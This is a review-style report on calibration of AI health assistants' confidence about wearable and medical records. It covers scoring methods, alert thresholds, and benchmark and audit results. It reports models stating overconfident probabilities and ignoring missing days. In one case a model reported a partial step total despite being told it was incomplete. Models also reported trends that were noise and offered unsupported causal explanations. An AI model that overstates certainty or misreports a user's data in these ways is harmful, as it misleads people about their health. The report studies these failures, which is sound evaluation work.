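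Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women about to have surgery, its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted.

The Brier score reflects both properties, but its size depends on the base rate. Telling 1,000 watch owners that each has a 2% chance of atrial fibrillation gives a score of about 0.02, which looks excellent. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the assistant's score by the score for always stating the base rate, then subtracting the result from 1. An assistant that always states the base rate scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The ten warnings at 90% score 1 − 0.25/0.21, or about −0.19, which is worse than stating the base rate without knowing anything about the individual cases.

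Methods for improving stated confidence can make it less useful by giving similar confidence to most answers. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) found that some methods got a low ECE on questions about medical images by keeping their confidence near the average accuracy. One had an ECE of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.69, while the paper's own method had an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.93. The paper's method is probably better for a user who wants to know which answers to check, because its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

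Differences in accuracy also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models assign 90% confidence to every answer, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 70%. Their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.20, although neither model's confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Yang and colleagues therefore compare models on questions that both got right or both got wrong, among other controls. With these controls, the model that had looked better calibrated often no longer did.

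### Right on average, wrong for the young and the old

All of these measures are averages over the people in the test. An assistant that tells everyone with an Apple hypertension alert that they have a 69% chance of hypertension is calibrated for US adults as a whole, with an overall ECE of zero. But the chance is 47% for those under 30 and 81% for those aged 60 or over, so the assistant overstates the risk for the younger group by 22 points and understates it for the older group by 12.

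Calibration can also get worse with age. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.096 for patients under 40 and 0.173 for the oldest age band. The model also distinguished between patients less accurately in the oldest band, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.93, and a single figure for all patients would hide both problems.

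The stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, including overlapping groups (*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, 2026). The overlap matters because everyone belongs to many groups. Among people with a hypertension alert, a 25-year-old Black man belongs to one group in which 47% have hypertension and another in which 75% do. Although both figures are correct for their groups, neither is his own probability. To estimate that better, an assistant needs data on people who are both young and Black.

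Adding characteristics makes the groups smaller, and *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that multicalibration covers only groups that are large enough. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration for every combination of characteristics "practically unachievable". A user with five years of blood test, sleep and heart rate data has a combination that nobody else shares. Researchers can therefore show that an assistant is calibrated for people who share some of the user's characteristics, but they can't show that it is calibrated for that user alone.

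### Scoring claims about one person

One user's history provides too little data to score the assistant's confidence reliably. Suppose all ten warnings went to the same person. Even if 90% was the right confidence, seven or fewer would prove true about 7% of the time, so seven correct warnings out of ten would be only weak evidence that the assistant is overconfident. Telling a true rate of 90% from one of 80% takes roughly 85 warnings with known outcomes (for a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). A user who gets one confirmed outcome every three months would need about 21 years to reach that number.

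Daily watch readings are correlated from one day to the next, so they carry less information than the same number of independent readings. If readings one day apart have correlation r, and the correlation is multiplied by r for each additional day between them, then n readings carry about as much information about the average as n × (1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, 90 daily readings carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. Predictions can overlap in the same way. If an assistant says on 30 consecutive mornings that its user is probably coming down with something, and the user then catches a cold, that should count as roughly one correct prediction, not 30.

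In an N-of-1 trial, a single person alternates between treatments to find out which works for them. Even specialists who run these trials often ignore the correlation between successive measurements. A recent systematic review found that 83.8% of medical N-of-1 publications did so, according to *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*. Spacing the readings further apart reduces the correlation, as *Accommodating Serial Correlation and Sequential Design Elements in Personalized Studies* explains, but it also leaves fewer readings.

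Many claims have no outcome to check. A cuff can check a blood pressure estimate, and a few more weeks of data can check a trend, but nothing in the record can settle whether stress caused a bad month. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider scoring open-ended answers an unsolved problem, because correctness and confidence have no agreed definitions when many answers are valid. An assistant can replace the causal claim with a forecast, such as "your resting heart rate will be back below 60 within three weeks of the deadline". That is easy to score, but a correct forecast would not show that stress was the cause, since unusually high readings tend to fall anyway.

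A claim can also prove correct when the evidence for it was poor. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports only stomach pain and fever. A model that answers "food poisoning" may be right, but the same symptoms fit appendicitis or a urinary tract infection. If the answer is right, a score based only on the outcome gives full credit for high confidence, although the model should have asked another question first.

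### When follow-up depends on the alert

People who get a warning are more likely to see a doctor than people who get reassurance, so the recorded outcomes are a biased sample. Statisticians call this partial verification bias. It makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*.

Of the 1,000 watch owners, the watch flagged 67 and did not flag 933, two of whom have atrial fibrillation. Suppose all 67 flagged people have a medical-grade recording, but only a tenth of the other 933 do. On average, the records then contain 18 true alerts, 49 false alerts, 0.2 missed cases and 93 people correctly left unflagged. From these records, sensitivity appears to be 99% instead of 90%, and specificity appears to be 66% instead of 95%.

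The positive predictive value is still 27%, because every flagged person had the follow-up. So ordinary care records can show whether an assistant's warnings are calibrated, as long as follow-up doesn't depend on anything else that predicts the disease, but they show much less about whether its reassurances are.

The standard correction counts each unflagged person who had the recording ten times, to represent the nine others who did not. On average this gives the right number of missed cases, but a single study can be far off. There is an 81% chance that neither of the two missed cases is among the people checked, in which case the corrected sensitivity is 100%. If one of them is, it counts as ten, and the sensitivity falls to 64%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* covers this situation. Its example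 is prostate cancer screening, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood marker is above a threshold.

*Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) refines a method that assumes who gets checked depends only on the recorded data. This assumption may not hold for health app users. Someone who feels unwell may see a doctor despite a reassuring answer, and the app may have no record of how they felt.

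### Ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. This works with any model, and users can read the result. But the number depends on how the question is phrased, and it combines how well the model detects its own errors with how well it puts that into words. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave models an answer and asked how likely it was to be right. The stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

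Another method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers name the same cause, the confidence is 80%. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found this better calibrated than stated confidence on questions about medical images, though it takes more computing. But a model can repeat the same mistake. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is a fever, who might have flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model that has learned to favour common diseases may answer "flu" nearly every time, so its consistency reflects that bias more than the patient's condition.

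Developers can also calculate confidence from probabilities inside the model. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers then score low, so researchers often use an average instead. The average can be high even when the model gave a low probability to the one token that determined the answer. Suppose a diagnosis has five tokens, the first with a probability of 10% and the other four, which only finish the word or phrase, with 99% each. The whole answer has a probability of under 10%, but the average is 81%. Ren and colleagues found a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity" that scored 0.754 in this way.

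Token confidence also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang scored identical answers after different prompts, across five models and four sets of questions. The mean token confidence was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed whether token confidence or stated confidence looked better calibrated. A company that reports a calibration figure should therefore say how it measured confidence.

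Conformal prediction gives a range with a guarantee instead of a single probability. Suppose a developer has a model's cholesterol predictions for 99 earlier users and knows how far off each was. The developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, say 30 mg/dL. If the prediction for a new user is 200, the range is 170 to 230, and ranges made this way contain the true result at least 90% of the time. The guarantee requires the new user to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that the 100 people were equally likely to have come in any order.

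This guarantee is also an average. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports coverage of 88.7% for Hispanic college graduates, among the lowest of the groups, and the underlying model was most overconfident for them. Computing a separate error limit for each group helps if each group has enough people. Exchangeability is harder to defend when the earlier cases are one user's own past results, because it fails if the user's health is changing, and users usually want to find out whether it is.

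The remaining option is for the assistant to decline to answer when its confidence is low. Researchers can plot how accuracy rises as the assistant declines more questions, but the refusals are awkward to score. If researchers leave them out, a model that refuses every hard question looks well calibrated, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess at 25% on their four-option questions. Many benchmarks instead give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

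Ren and colleagues compared 27 of these methods on simulated consultations that revealed the patient's information in steps, and none was consistently best. Stated confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses best on two sets of doctor–patient dialogues, while repeated sampling did best on written exam cases. Their own method checks whether the evidence is complete by retrieving the symptoms expected with a suspected disease and marking each as supported, missing or contradicted. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gives appendicitis a confidence of 30 out of 100 because decisive symptoms are missing. This seems the most useful idea for personal records, which have many gaps, because the assistant can also use the list of what is missing to decide what to ask.

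### When an assistant should speak up

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't determine whether to flag something. That also depends on the consequences. Let B be the benefit of a true alert, meaning how much better off a person with the condition is if the assistant flags it. Let H be the harm of a false alarm to a person without the condition. If the probability of the condition is p, flagging brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when:

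p > H / (H + B)

The rule adapts one for treatment from Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). It can also be used in reverse, to infer a person's values from their threshold. A man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, according to *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*.

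For the user whose resting heart rate rose from 58 to 64, there is a 13% chance that the rise reflects illness. If a true alert does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold for alerting is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so the assistant should mention the rise. Among 100 such users, 13 true alerts would bring 117 units of benefit and 87 false alerts would bring 87 units of harm, where one unit is the harm from one false alert. If a true alert does only four times as much good, the threshold is 20% and the assistant should not mention the rise, because the benefit falls to 52 units while the harm remains 87.

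Users differ in how much they mind a false alarm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a term for this because patients often weigh harms and benefits differently. Someone for whom a false alarm is twice as bad has a threshold of 2/(2 + 9), or 18%, instead of 10%, and would rather not hear about the heart rate. An assistant could ask its users how much they mind false alarms, whereas a watch alert with a fixed cut-off applies the same threshold to everyone.

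The same reasoning gives a score for a whole system, called net benefit, where t is the threshold:

net benefit = true alerts/N − (false alerts/N) × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, the atrial fibrillation watch scores 0.018 − 0.049/9, or about 0.013, equivalent to 13 true alerts per 1,000 owners with no false alarms. Flagging nobody scores zero and flagging everybody scores −0.089, so the watch is worth having. For owners with a threshold of 30%, its score is slightly negative, so they would be better off without alerts.

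Net benefit also shows how poor calibration leads to worse decisions. The assistant that gave the ill a 90% chance of disease and the healthy an 80% chance had a perfect AUROC, but anyone who orders tests for people above a 10% threshold would test all 67. With calibrated numbers, they would test only the 18 who need it.

The formula treats each alert as a separate decision. But if users start to ignore alerts after several false ones, each false alarm also reduces the benefit of later true alerts, so the threshold should be higher. The threshold also depends on what the assistant recommends. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds, a lower one for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without a test, and an assistant can similarly suggest something milder than a doctor's visit. Suppose the threshold for recommending a visit is 20%, and checking the pulse by hand for a week does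 a tenth as much harm as a visit and nearly as much good. The threshold for suggesting the pulse check is then about 2.4%. At a 13% chance of illness, the assistant should suggest the check and wait for the results before deciding whether to recommend a visit.

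## Controlled tests of models: accuracy and stated confidence

A threshold for speaking up works only if the assistant's probabilities are roughly right. Researchers have tested models' confidence mostly on quiz questions, medical images and written cases. When they test models on personal records, they usually measure only accuracy.

### Confidence on general questions

ConfidenceBench is the most direct test of stated confidence in large commercial models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 four-option questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. They kept the questions private so that no model could have trained on them. None of the questions is medical. A quarter are puzzles about moving objects, a quarter are calculations with several steps, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest ask for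 facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

The table shows five of the models and a human volunteer. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score for always stating that accuracy | Scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
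| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. On the Brier score alone this is thin, because the top two models tie to three decimal places and each varies more than that from run to run. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a less accurate model that ties must have the more informative confidence. The scaled score shows a clear gap between the two. The volunteer did best on that measure, with internet access and one minute per question, though one person is not much of a comparison group.

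Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% every time. A well-calibrated model can also score worse than this, because a guesser who is wrong three times in four is fairly predictable. For example, a model that is right 67% of the time and always says 67% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, scored better than 0.22. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by stating its own average accuracy every time. Nearly all its probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

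On the unknowable questions, the better models mostly gave their confidence as 25%, and they were right more often than that. This is encouraging for an assistant that has to notice when it lacks data. However, three missing days in a week of step counts are much easier to overlook than the fact that nobody can work out the colour of a kiosk.

Calibration improved quickly over three versions of Claude Opus, from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 (lower is better). But Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, did worse than both models from the previous generation. The test included none of the models that led in late 2026.

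### Confidence on medical images

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* covers eight open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, that answer questions about X-rays and scans. All eight were overconfident, with average confidence 19 to 34 percentage points above accuracy. The gap did not shrink with size. Between the 2-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose from 56% to 65% and confidence from 86% to 95%, so the gap stayed at 30 points.

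A simple correction called Platt scaling removes most of this error. Using questions with known answers, a developer fits an S-shaped curve that converts the model's confidence into the share of answers that were right, then applies the curve to new questions. For the mid-sized models, this lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, the remaining error was about 0.10, so part of the improvement depends on how the answers are binned. The AUROC did not change, as expected of a recalibration.

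Improving discrimination requires new information. The same researchers added a signal of whether the model's answer depended on the image. Such methods can get this signal by altering the image and checking whether the answer changes. Adding it raised the AUROC by an average of 7.3 points on open questions. Something similar might work for personal records. If an assistant gives the same explanation after someone removes the sleep data, it was not using it.

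The correction also needs known outcomes from similar questions. A curve fitted to radiology questions may not suit questions about five years of cholesterol results. Senoglu and colleagues tested SteerConf, which asks a model for its confidence under several levels of caution and combines the answers, on three sets of image questions and found that good calibration on one set did not carry over to the others. The ECE was 0.05 on the easiest set, where the model was right 70% of the time, 0.30 on a set where it was right 46% of the time, and 0.49 on the hardest, where it was right 24% of the time. Those figures fit a model that gives about 75% confidence whatever the difficulty, and so looks calibrated on the easiest set only because its accuracy there is close to 75%.

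Senoglu and colleagues instead trained two small models to lower their confidence when evidence disappears. They made versions of each question by replacing its image with a black square and by altering its answer options, then trained the models so that their change in confidence matched their change in accuracy. Averaged over the three sets, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.16 for one model and from 0.56 to 0.17 for the other, while AUROC rose from about 0.54 to 0.69 for both.

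Two further results show that calibration can improve without discrimination improving. When the researchers left out the part of the training that ties confidence to evidence, the ECE on the easiest set improved by 10% but the AUROC fell by 20%. On the hardest set, full training cut one model's ECE from 0.66 to 0.18, but every method's AUROC stayed between 0.47 and 0.52. The trained model stated suitably low confidence on these questions, which it usually got wrong, but its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones and so would not help a user decide which to check.

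Medical training does not necessarily help either. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, compared four small models on 1,179 closed questions about medical images. LLaVA-Med, a model fine-tuned on biomedical data, had an average ECE of 0.44, against 0.33 and 0.28 for two general models. The paper suggests that such fine-tuning may damage calibration, but the evidence is weak. The general models differ from LLaVA-Med in more than their training data, and the fourth model, MedVLM-R1, is also medical and had the lowest ECE, 0.26. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, so the training method may matter more than the subject. None of the four models had an AUROC above 0.57 when simply asked for its confidence.

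Du and colleagues also tried telling the models that they would be punished for confident wrong answers. This lowered LLaVA-Med's error only from 0.44 to 0.42 and raised Molmo's from 0.28 to 0.31. Challenging each answer and having a second model reassess the confidence worked better, lowering LLaVA-Med's error to 0.26.

### Confidence on medical text

An assistant that reads a personal record usually has only part of the relevant information. The consultations simulated by Ren and colleagues come closest to this situation. They took 583 cases from three sources (synthetic patients, real doctor–patient dialogues and licensing exams) and asked two language models for a diagnosis after revealing 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each case. A model's confidence should rise with its accuracy.

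On the synthetic patients, with one of the models, the study's evidence-checking method beat the average of the 27 existing methods by 0.41 in the correlation between confidence and accuracy and by 0.13 in AUROC. Both measures show whether confidence is higher when answers are more accurate, but not whether the level of confidence matches the accuracy, so the study provides little evidence about calibration.

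Real answers to health questions are paragraphs, and most contain no probability. Researchers grade these answers against written criteria. HealthBench, a widely used benchmark, has about 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria from physicians. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google Research built RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for assistants that use personal data, after a panel of experts had reviewed 4,000 real user queries. RubricsTree's scores agreed with a separate panel of six experts much better than an earlier automatic grader's scores did (0.88 against 0.29, where 1 is perfect).

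To test the grader RubricsTree, Zhang and colleagues gave an assistant inaccurate user data. RubricsTree scored the resulting answer lower than the original answer in more than 93% of cases. This shows that the grader can detect the damage, but it doesn't show whether assistants notice when their data are wrong. Grading criteria can reward an assistant for admitting that it doesn't know, but measuring calibration also requires recording how sure each claim sounded and whether it proved true.

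### Accuracy on real wearable records

*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses records much like those of an assistant's users. The records come from 200 real people. They contain up to 500 days of 16 daily measurements, including resting heart rate, sleep and steps, plus 17 blood markers and the person's age, sex, body mass index and ethnicity. The paper has 4,084 questions based on these records, each with ten options, so guessing scores 10%. About two thirds are data questions, such as which two signals move together most closely. The rest are health questions, such as how to describe someone's step count in a summary of metabolic risk.

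A program computed the correct answers from each person's measurements. It found the two signals that moved together most closely by calculating the correlation for each candidate pair, allowing one to lag the other by up to three days, and taking the strongest. It classified blood results by comparing glucose, A1c, triglycerides, HDL cholesterol and a measure of insulin resistance with clinical cut-offs. For some health questions, the researchers started from a published finding supported by at least two independent studies, then checked whether it applied to the person. One of these checks counted resting heart rate as raised when it was at least 1.5 standard deviations above the person's average for the last 28 days.

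That rule would flag a stable person on about 24 days a year if daily values follow a bell curve. The benchmark would mark a model correct for saying the heart rate is raised on those days, whether or not anything is wrong. The scores therefore measure how well a model applies a rule to a record, not how often it interprets someone's health correctly.

The researchers also removed borderline cases. For patterns they found in the data, a correlation had to be at least 0.5 and have the same sign in both halves of a 28-day window. In comparisons, the winning option had to beat the runner-up by at least 0.15. The result also had to hold when any single day was removed and in at least 80% of 30 random resamplings of the days. They dropped users whose records were ambiguous. These exclusions make the marking fair, but they remove the records for which a good assistant should say that it can't tell.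 WearableQA also collects no stated confidence, so a high score is no evidence that a model would recognise an unclear record.

The 14 models scored between 19.6% and 72.9%:

| Model | Data questions | Health questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 67.8% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.3% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.0% | 63.5% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with Python | 72.9% | 68.1% | 71.3% |
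| Gemma 4 26B (best open model) | 33.8% | 59.8% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.6% | 31.7% | 19.6% |

All the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on interpretation than on the calculations that should come before it, so a user may get a fluent and medically sensible explanation based on a wrong number. Letting the model run code largely fixes this. When GPT-5.4 could write and run Python code, its score on data questions rose by 28 points. When it was given charts of the data instead of text, its overall score fell to 37% or lower. The accuracy of a commercial assistant may therefore depend as much on whether it runs code for a given question as on which model it uses.

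Questions about the shape of a trend were harder than the leading model's overall score suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 63%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 62%. No model got more than 42% on questions about how long a signal took to recover after a disturbance.

Some models also seem to answer from general knowledge instead of the record. Lee and colleagues compared questions about pairs of signals that are related almost by definition, such as steps and active calories, with questions about pairs whose relation varies between people, such as resting heart rate and stress. The relationships were equally strong in both groups. GPT-5.4 was right on 63% of the first kind and 15% of the second, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88% and 36%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98% and 94%, so this is not a limit of language models in general. The second group has only 29 questions, so its margins of error are wide. A model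 that fails in this way would describe a typical person's data instead of the user's, probably with some confidence.

### Newer models and missing data

Results for late-2026 models come from *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026). The three researchers work at Sports Vision AI and built the product they tested, which computes answers in fixed code and passes them to a model. For comparison, they also gave models the raw data. They used 45 days of data for each of ten synthetic people and gave most of these datasets a problem that occurs in real exports, such as steps counted by both a phone and a watch, a change of watch, or days with no data.

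With the raw data, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 98% of the 100 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra 96% and Gemini 4 Neon 82%. Nearly all of Gemini's shortfall came from answers that hit a length limit. These scores can't be compared with those on WearableQA, because questions such as how many steps someone took last week are much easier than finding the strongest of many correlations.

Unlike WearableQA, this test let models answer "unknown", which was the only correct answer to five questions because days were missing. All three of the newer models answered "unknown" every time. Five questions are weak evidence, though, because a model that gives this answer to such questions only 55% of the time would still get all five right about once in 20 attempts. Two older open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1, gave a number every time when they had the raw data.

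Kodathala and colleagues also tested six open models on real Fitbit records from 16 people in public datasets. For eight of the questions about these records, "unknown" was the only correct answer. Given the raw data, the models answered "unknown" in 12 of 48 attempts (25%), compared with 16 of 30 (53%) on the synthetic records. The models therefore usually failed to notice that a real record was incomplete. This is the best available evidence on the question, though the samples are small and the newer commercial models were not tested.

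Computing the answer in advance did not solve the problem. In one synthetic case, Llama 3.3 70B had information from the product that the step total covered only four of seven days and that the true total was unknown, but it reported the partial total anyway. On the real records, the models answered "unknown" in 3 of 48 attempts with the product, even less often than with the raw data.

Models also reported trends that were only noise. One question asked whether heart rate variability had risen, fallen or stayed flat over four weeks, and eight of the ten synthetic people had no built-in trend. Across all nine models, only 44% of the answers from raw data were correct. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B compared weekly averages and reported a decline that did not exist. The product answered correctly every time, but that result overstates its accuracy because its rule for declaring a trend works well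 for people who have none.

A second set of questions shows how much such scores depend on definitions. With the raw data, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67% on 120 answerable questions from PHIA, an earlier benchmark with synthetic users. It scored 57% when Kodathala and colleagues marked the same answers against PHIA's own key, which often counts "the last 7 days" as eight days and treats time in bed as sleep. A lower score may therefore partly reflect a faulty key. Differing definitions also cause difficulty for an assistant when two apps define sleep differently.

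### What the benchmarks leave out

Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, reviewed eight benchmarks in which people ask about their own tracked data. They sorted 27,801 test questions into six categories, none of which concerns how sure an answer should be. Data analysis accounts for 99.5% of the questions, and most of these ask for a simple fact about one measurement, such as an average or a total. Only 0.2% concern data quality, and few ask for advice based on the user's data.

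The reviewers found that the benchmarks usually assume a clear question and a clean, complete record. Real users often ask vague questions and expect the assistant to ask what they mean, but every reusable benchmark allows only one reply. One of the eight labels questions that need clarification as unanswerable. None tests whether a model notices a change in how data is collected, such as when a user buys a new watch. Only one includes questions about changes in medication, although a new medicine is one of the first things a doctor would ask about when someone's heart rate rises. Only two collected data from real people.

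The review covers papers up to June 2026, so it does not include WearableQA, which adds real records, or AskWearables, which adds missing days and changes of device. Another recent benchmark, *BALMS* (2026), uses three real datasets that span months to years. Models predict a person's mental wellbeing score from phone and watch data, and *BALMS* measures how far the prediction is from the person's own rating. That rating is closer to an outcome than an answer computed by a rule from the same record, but the prediction is a single number with no stated confidence.

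To show how far a user can rely on an assistant's confidence, a test would need real personal records, a stated confidence for each claim, and a later outcome that confirms or refutes it. None of these tests has all three:

| Test | Records | Stated confidence | Standard of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | None | Yes | Known answers to general questions |
| Senoglu and colleagues | One medical image per question | Yes | Reference answers |
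| Ren and colleagues | Single cases, some of them synthetic | Yes | Recorded diagnoses |
| Lee and colleagues | Real, up to 500 days | No | Rules applied to the same record |
| Kodathala and colleagues | Synthetic, and some real Fitbit data | Only "unknown" | Values computed from the data |
| *BALMS* | Real, months to years | No | The person's own rating |

These tests therefore can't show how often an assistant is right when it says it is 80% sure that a change in someone's record reflects illness. A test that could show this seems feasible. Shah and colleagues had years of blood results from Israel, along with later diagnoses of kidney disease. Researchers could cut such records off at a certain date, ask an assistant for the probability of a diagnosis within five years, and compare its answers with the later diagnoses. They would have to allow for people whose disease went undiagnosed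 because nobody tested them.

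## Audits of explanations: claims that go beyond the data

People usually want to know why an odd day in their data happened. An explanation such as stress has no later outcome to check it against, but researchers can still check whether the data support it. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 14,922 explanations of unusual days in students' lives for epistemic overreach, which occurs when an explanation implies more than the available data can justify. Such an explanation may still be true, since a student may well have been stressed on a day with few steps, even though nobody can tell that from the step count.

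### How the audit worked

The data come from StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, three studies of US college students that tracked activity, sleep and phone use and repeatedly asked students about their mood. Zhu and colleagues looked for days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. They sampled 829 such days from 432 students and gave language models the data for each day and the two days before it.

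That threshold flags about 58 days a year even when nothing has changed, so ordinary variation is probably the best explanation for many of these days. The prompts discouraged that answer by telling the model that the day deviated "substantially" from the baseline and asking what may have contributed.

The models explained each day three times, with more data each time. The first time, they had activity, sleep and any mood reports. The second time, they also had signals such as phone use, calls and conversation. The third time, they also had context: classes and deadlines in StudentLife, and location and the university calendar in the other two datasets.

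The audit also used two prompts. The open prompt was a request for an explanation with mild reminders, such as to separate observations from interpretations. The bounded prompt turned the reminders into rules. The model had to use only the listed data, acknowledge gaps, propose only causes it could trace to the data, and use phrases such as "may suggest" where the evidence was weak. Even the open prompt encourages more caution than a question like "why did I sleep so badly?", so ordinary users may get more overreach than the audit found.

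Three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5 nano) wrote the explanations, and a larger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each explanation by answering 16 yes-or-no questions. Four questions are about the order of events, and three each are about unsupported causes, overconfidence, missing data and diagnosis. One question, for example, is whether the explanation treats two things that happened together as cause and effect. The score is the share of questions answered yes, so 0.125 means two problems out of 16.

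### What the judge found

With the open prompt, the average score was 0.168 in StudentLife, 0.139 in GLOBEM and 0.142 in CollegeExperience, or between two and three problems per explanation. With the bounded prompt, the averages were 0.098, 0.083 and 0.090, or roughly one and a half problems. The effect depended heavily on the model (each cell gives the open score, then the bounded one):

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
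|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.121, 0.066 | 0.054, 0.042 | 0.090, 0.060 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.170, 0.148 | 0.155, 0.127 | 0.137, 0.128 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.214, 0.080 | 0.207, 0.080 | 0.200, 0.082 |

GPT-5 nano accounts for between two thirds and three quarters of the average improvement. Qwen improved only slightly. Llama had the lowest scores, but these don't show that its explanations are the best, because a model that only lists the numbers scores zero.

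Unsupported causes were the most common problem. With the open prompt, the judge answered yes to 30% to 39% of the questions about causes, depending on the dataset, 23% to 26% of those about overconfidence, and 17% to 22% of those about diagnosis, which includes inferring a psychological state. The models almost never got the order of events wrong. They also rarely ignored missing data, but every prompt included a summary of what was missing. In the AskWearables test, open models had to find the gaps in real Fitbit records themselves and usually failed.

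In one case, a student's mood rating fell from 3 to 2 to 1 over three days. GPT-5 nano correctly described the low mood but then suggested possible causes that the data did not support, and the judge marked seven problems. In another, the record listed a student's sleep as 25.67 hours, which is longer than a day, and labelled it poor sleep. The number presumably comes from how the dataset processes sleep. GPT-5 nano called the value unusual for this student and again suggested possible causes. None of the 16 questions covers whether the model should have questioned the measurement.

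The bounded prompt did not always prevent this. One student's record for a day showed almost no activity and nearly 14 hours of sleep. Llama wrote that it could not determine the reason conclusively but offered interpretations anyway, and the judge marked five problems. StudentLife tracked students through their phones, so a phone left on a desk all day might produce the same record. For a similar day from another student, GPT-5 nano described the readings, compared them with the previous days and named no cause. The judge marked no problems in that explanation.

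### Why "may suggest stress" can still overreach

A claim needs evidence even when it is hedged. Suppose a student feels stressed on 30% of days, and has low activity on 20% of stressed days and 16% of other days. Low activity then has a likelihood ratio of 20/16, or 1.25, so it raises the probability of stress that day from 30% to about 35%. "Your low activity may suggest stress" implies a stronger connection than that.

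The explanation also singles out stress from many possible causes, including heavy rain, a cold, a free Saturday and a flat battery. If the data don't favour stress over these, naming only stress is misleading, even with "may". The usual calibration scores can't penalise the claim that stress may be the cause, because it can hardly turn out false. It would be more accurate to tell the student that their activity was low, that this barely changes the chance that they were stressed, and that they can judge this better than the assistant can.

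The bounded prompt has a related weakness. It instructed models not to assert that one thing caused another unless the data contained both, but both can be in the data without one causing the other. A model could follow this rule and still attribute a low mood to a short night's sleep, and the judge could then mark it down for treating an association as a cause.

### The effects of more data and stricter instructions

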